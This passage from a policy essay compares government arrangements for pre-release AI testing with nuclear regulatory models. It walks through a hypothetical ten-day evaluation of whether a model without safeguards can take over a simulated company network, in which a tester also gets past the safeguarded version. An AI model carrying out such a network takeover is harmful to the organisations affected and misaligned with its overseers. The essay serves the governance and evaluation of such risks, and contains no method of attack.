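Suppose a developer offers a government ten days with a new model before a fixed release date. The example rests on the following assumptions:

- The government cannot delay the release.
- The developer provides two versions through its own servers, one with safeguards and one without.
- The testers have prepared their tests, and everyone has signed the contracts in advance.
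- The contracts protect trade secrets and the details of any attack, but allow the testers or the government to publish a summary.
- Otherwise, each arrangement follows the publication rules of its nuclear counterpart.

The testers want to know whether the version of the model without safeguards can take over a simulated company network. They want to run 59 attempts, which would give them about a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success if the model succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Each attempt takes 20 hours. Setup takes one day, and the analysis and the developer's reply take three, which leaves six of the ten days, or 144 hours, for testing. Each simulated network can be used for seven attempts in that time, so the testers need nine networks running at once. With only four, they could make 28 attempts and would have a 24 per cent chance (0.95²⁸) of seeing no successes from the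 same model.

| Arrangement | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Who sees the result | Who may publish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers inside government, as in Japan | The government's testers | The same testers | Ministers, officials and the developer | The government |
| Separate agency, as in France before 2025 | The agency | The agency | The government, the developer and then the public | The agency |
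| National laboratory, as in the United States | The laboratory, to the government's specification | The laboratory | The agency that ordered the work and the developer | That agency; the laboratory may publish separately after a comment period |
| Private firm chosen by the government, as in Germany | The firm, within a scope the government sets | The firm | The government and the developer | The government |

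On the sixth day, a tester also gets the safeguarded version to carry out the attack. The developer replies that the loophole is minor and that it will release the model on schedule.

In-house testers can report a finding to a minister the same day, and the minister can call the developer. But the minister also decides whether to make the finding public, and may be hoping that the developer will build a data centre in the country.

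A separate agency could announce that the safeguards had failed without explaining how they failed. It would have to publish faster than IRSN, whose opinions normally appeared 15 to 30 days after delivery. On that timetable, people would have been using the model for at least two weeks before seeing the warning.

The laboratory could do the test equally well, but the NRC's standard terms give the agency at least 60 days to comment before a laboratory publishes, which is six times as long as the whole test. The government would need both new terms for AI and a standing order that lets work begin on the first day.

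A private firm could be just as fast, and a government that hired several could compare their results. In Germany, the ministry chooses the TÜV and recovers the cost from the operator. The White House accord lets developers choose their own auditors. Stein and colleagues note that auditors chosen by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be hired again. The developers have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and a committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they are keeping to the accord, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

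In-house testers have the advantage for a test this short, but only if a minister cannot suppress the result. ASNR has to publish its experts' opinions no later than the decision they support. AI testers usually have no decision to wait for, so a law could instead require them to publish a summary on the day of release. The government could still use laboratories for secret subjects and private firms for routine tests, as long as the in-house team knew enough to question their results.

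### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

Some experts reject nuclear models for AI altogether. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that these models inflate expectations and distract from practical rules for each sector. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) doubts that AI needs an equivalent of the IAEA, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Even *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Live Science), which favours copying INPO, concedes that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms and that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a model's files.

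These objections are convincing against a system in which inspectors count models as the IAEA counts uranium. They are weaker against borrowing from reactor regulation, where officials must check the claims of a company that knows more than they do. AI regulators would face that problem even if AI were less dangerous than a nuclear weapon. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (Khlaaf, 2023) calls the extinction risk behind many nuclear analogies hypothetical and unproven, but still draws on nuclear energy for ways to regulate AI.

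Horowitz and Kahn's preference for sector rules is harder to answer. A medical regulator knows more about hospitals than a general AI agency would, and a model that is harmless in one setting may be dangerous in another. But the regulators of hospitals, banks and power grids would all need people to test the same few models, and they could hardly hire a hundred testers each. Germany had a similar problem with its nuclear experts, and GRS works for several federal ministries and offices at once.
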